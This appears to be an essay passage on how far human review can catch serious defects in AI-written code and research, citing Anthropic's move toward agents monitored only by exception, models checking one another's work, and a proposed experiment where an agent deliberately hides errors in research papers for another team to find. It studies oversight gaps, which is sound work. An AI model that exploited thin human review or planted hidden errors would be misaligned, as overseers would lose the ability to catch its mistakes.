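Employees' accounts suggest that they are reading less of the private code. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, has described the adoption of AI as a series of steps. At step 3, when something goes wrong, people stop asking whether anyone read the code and ask what information the model lacked. Automated reviews and better instructions replace much of the reading, and people deal only with exceptions. At step 4, as Bodkin and colleagues quote it, hundreds or thousands of agents run,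 Claude starts most of them, and "you steer by intent and monitor by exception." Cherny wrote that Anthropic was on step 3 and pushing toward step 4, and that he had just reached step 4 himself.

Bodkin and colleagues object that none of this checks whether anyone understands the code. They want independent auditors to question the people responsible for a piece of AI research without letting them consult an AI. If those people couldn't explain the research, the auditors would hold up any release that depends on it. Bodkin and colleagues also quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who said his colleagues had no real choice but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read what another had written. He added that people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier.

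Cherny would presumably answer that his approach replaces one kind of checking with another. He tells companies to build trust in their automated checks before moving to the next step, much as Stannard did with his parser. The statements don't distinguish between a button in an app and the program that scores a safety test. If companies treat both the same way, that counts against the hope that people will go back to reading code closely once the stakes are high enough.

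In a survey that Bodkin and colleagues cite, 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, so ignorance of the danger can't be the whole reason for light review. Anthropic has predicted that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. This suggests that review is light more because checking is slow and delays have serious consequences than because failures do little harm.

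### The best-case argument, rebuilt

The best-case argument originally needed the premise that people review code lightly because checking it is hard. The cheap-failure explanation undermines that premise, but a version of the argument works without it:

1. Software has better tools for checking work than most fields have.
2. Even in software, people miss too many serious defects in AI work when a failure would be very expensive, because they don't make the extra effort or because the effort doesn't find the defects.
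3. In some other fields, serious mistakes are at least as hard to find, and people may not be able to undo the first one.

Therefore, in those fields people will let through mistakes that they cannot afford, although they have more reason to check.

The argument no longer relies on light review, so the fact that most bugs do little harm is no longer an objection to it. It now depends on its second premise, which is about what people miss when they have every reason to check carefully.

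The evidence for that premise is suggestive but thin. Knight and CrowdStrike let serious faults through despite the enormous sums at stake, but people introduced those faults without AI. The healthcare platform had inadequate backup monitors despite the effort spent checking it, but the woman who ran it had no training in software engineering. The seL4 proof supports the premise because testing alone had missed many defects, but it also weakens the premise because people willing to pay for a better method found them.

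Most of the studies of reviewers have the opposite limitation, because they used short exercises or ordinary open-source changes. No study described so far gave skilled reviewers dangerous AI-written code, good tools, plenty of time and a strong incentive, and then counted the mistakes they missed.

Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that comes close. One team would have an agent hide errors in a body of research papers, and another team would try to find them with help from its own agents. Errors hidden on purpose are probably harder to find than honest mistakes, so a poor result would be difficult to interpret. A good result would be more informative. If the second team found nearly all the errors within a few weeks, the limit on what review can catch would be high, and a company that wanted safer research could largely get it by paying for more review.
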